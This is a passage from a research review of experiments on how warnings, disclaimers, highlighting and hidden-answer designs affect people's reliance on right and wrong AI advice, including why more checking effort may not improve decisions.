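| Sceptical instruction (Peters and Scharlau) | not recorded | 0 | 0 | yes, in an earlier session |
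| Disclaimer, logic questions (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | little | +5 | +12 | yes |
| Highlighting, logic questions (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | more time | −14 | +18 | yes |
| Hidden answer, logic questions (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | much more time | −8 | +19 | yes |
| Hidden answer, jar estimates (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | nearly twice the relative time | −24 | +28 | yes |
| Error warning (Kupfer and colleagues) | more detailed pages | not reported | not reported | no |

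Most treatments that helped people reject wrong advice also made them reject more right advice, but the losses were often smaller than the gains. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong half the time, the forcing designs, for example, might have raised accuracy noticeably.

More effort did not reliably go with better decisions. Hiding the answer added the most time in its experiment and produced the largest shifts, but only the disclaimer, which added little time, improved both rates. Johnson's high-stakes group took longer but did not make better decisions. Villavicencio and colleagues' uncertainty display reduced searching with no detectable loss of accuracy.

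Broader reviews also find mixed results. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found positive effects on appropriate reliance, five found negative effects, and six found no explicit effect. Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. More specific descriptions of where an AI tends to fail look more promising. In one study they review, such descriptions improved error detection across three kinds of task.

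None of the experiments in the table randomly required or blocked a check after an initial answer, so the table shows the effects of the treatments, not of checking itself.

### Why more effort might not help

One possibility is that people check too superficially. In the recruitment experiment, warned people visited a larger number of detailed pages than the control group but spent less time on each (about 4.9 seconds against 5.7 for the first job, and 4.1 against 5.2 for the second). They spent no more total time on the pages about individual applicants. The warning seems to have spread their attention over more pages, which could explain why it didn't clearly improve their choices. The students studied by Manzey and colleagues are a more direct example, because they opened the necessary readings and still missed what they showed.

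People may also have had nothing useful to check. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, participants were not allowed to use outside sources, and in the image experiment they could only look at the same picture again. Spending more time on an image may not help someone who doesn't know what distinguishes a real face from a generated one. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the full article contained the answers, and people who read it caught about three quarters of the errors. The tasks were too different to compare this rate directly with the other experiments, but the result fits the evidence that Blanchard and colleagues review. They report that source citations are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

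The recruitment experiment also happened to include a check that couldn't reveal the answer. For the second job, the significant increases in checking were all on the chatbot transcripts, where people couldn't find the planted errors. People who opened more transcripts still chose slightly better applicants for that job (r = 0.22), which could again be because careful people both check more and choose better. The transcripts aren't a clean negative control, however, because they described applicants' personalities and could have helped people judge their suitability in other ways.

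A treatment may also change how suspicious participants are of the model's advice instead of how much effort they put into checking it. The clearest candidate is highlighting uncertain words in red. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and they rejected more of it whether it was right or wrong. They also spent longer on the advice, but the red words may have just made them doubt the model.

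The disclaimer is harder to explain. It told people to verify the advice, but they weren't supposed to use outside sources, so they could only reread the question and the model's argument. If the disclaimer did help on the logic questions, people may have read more critically in about the same time, or become suspicious of the weaker arguments.
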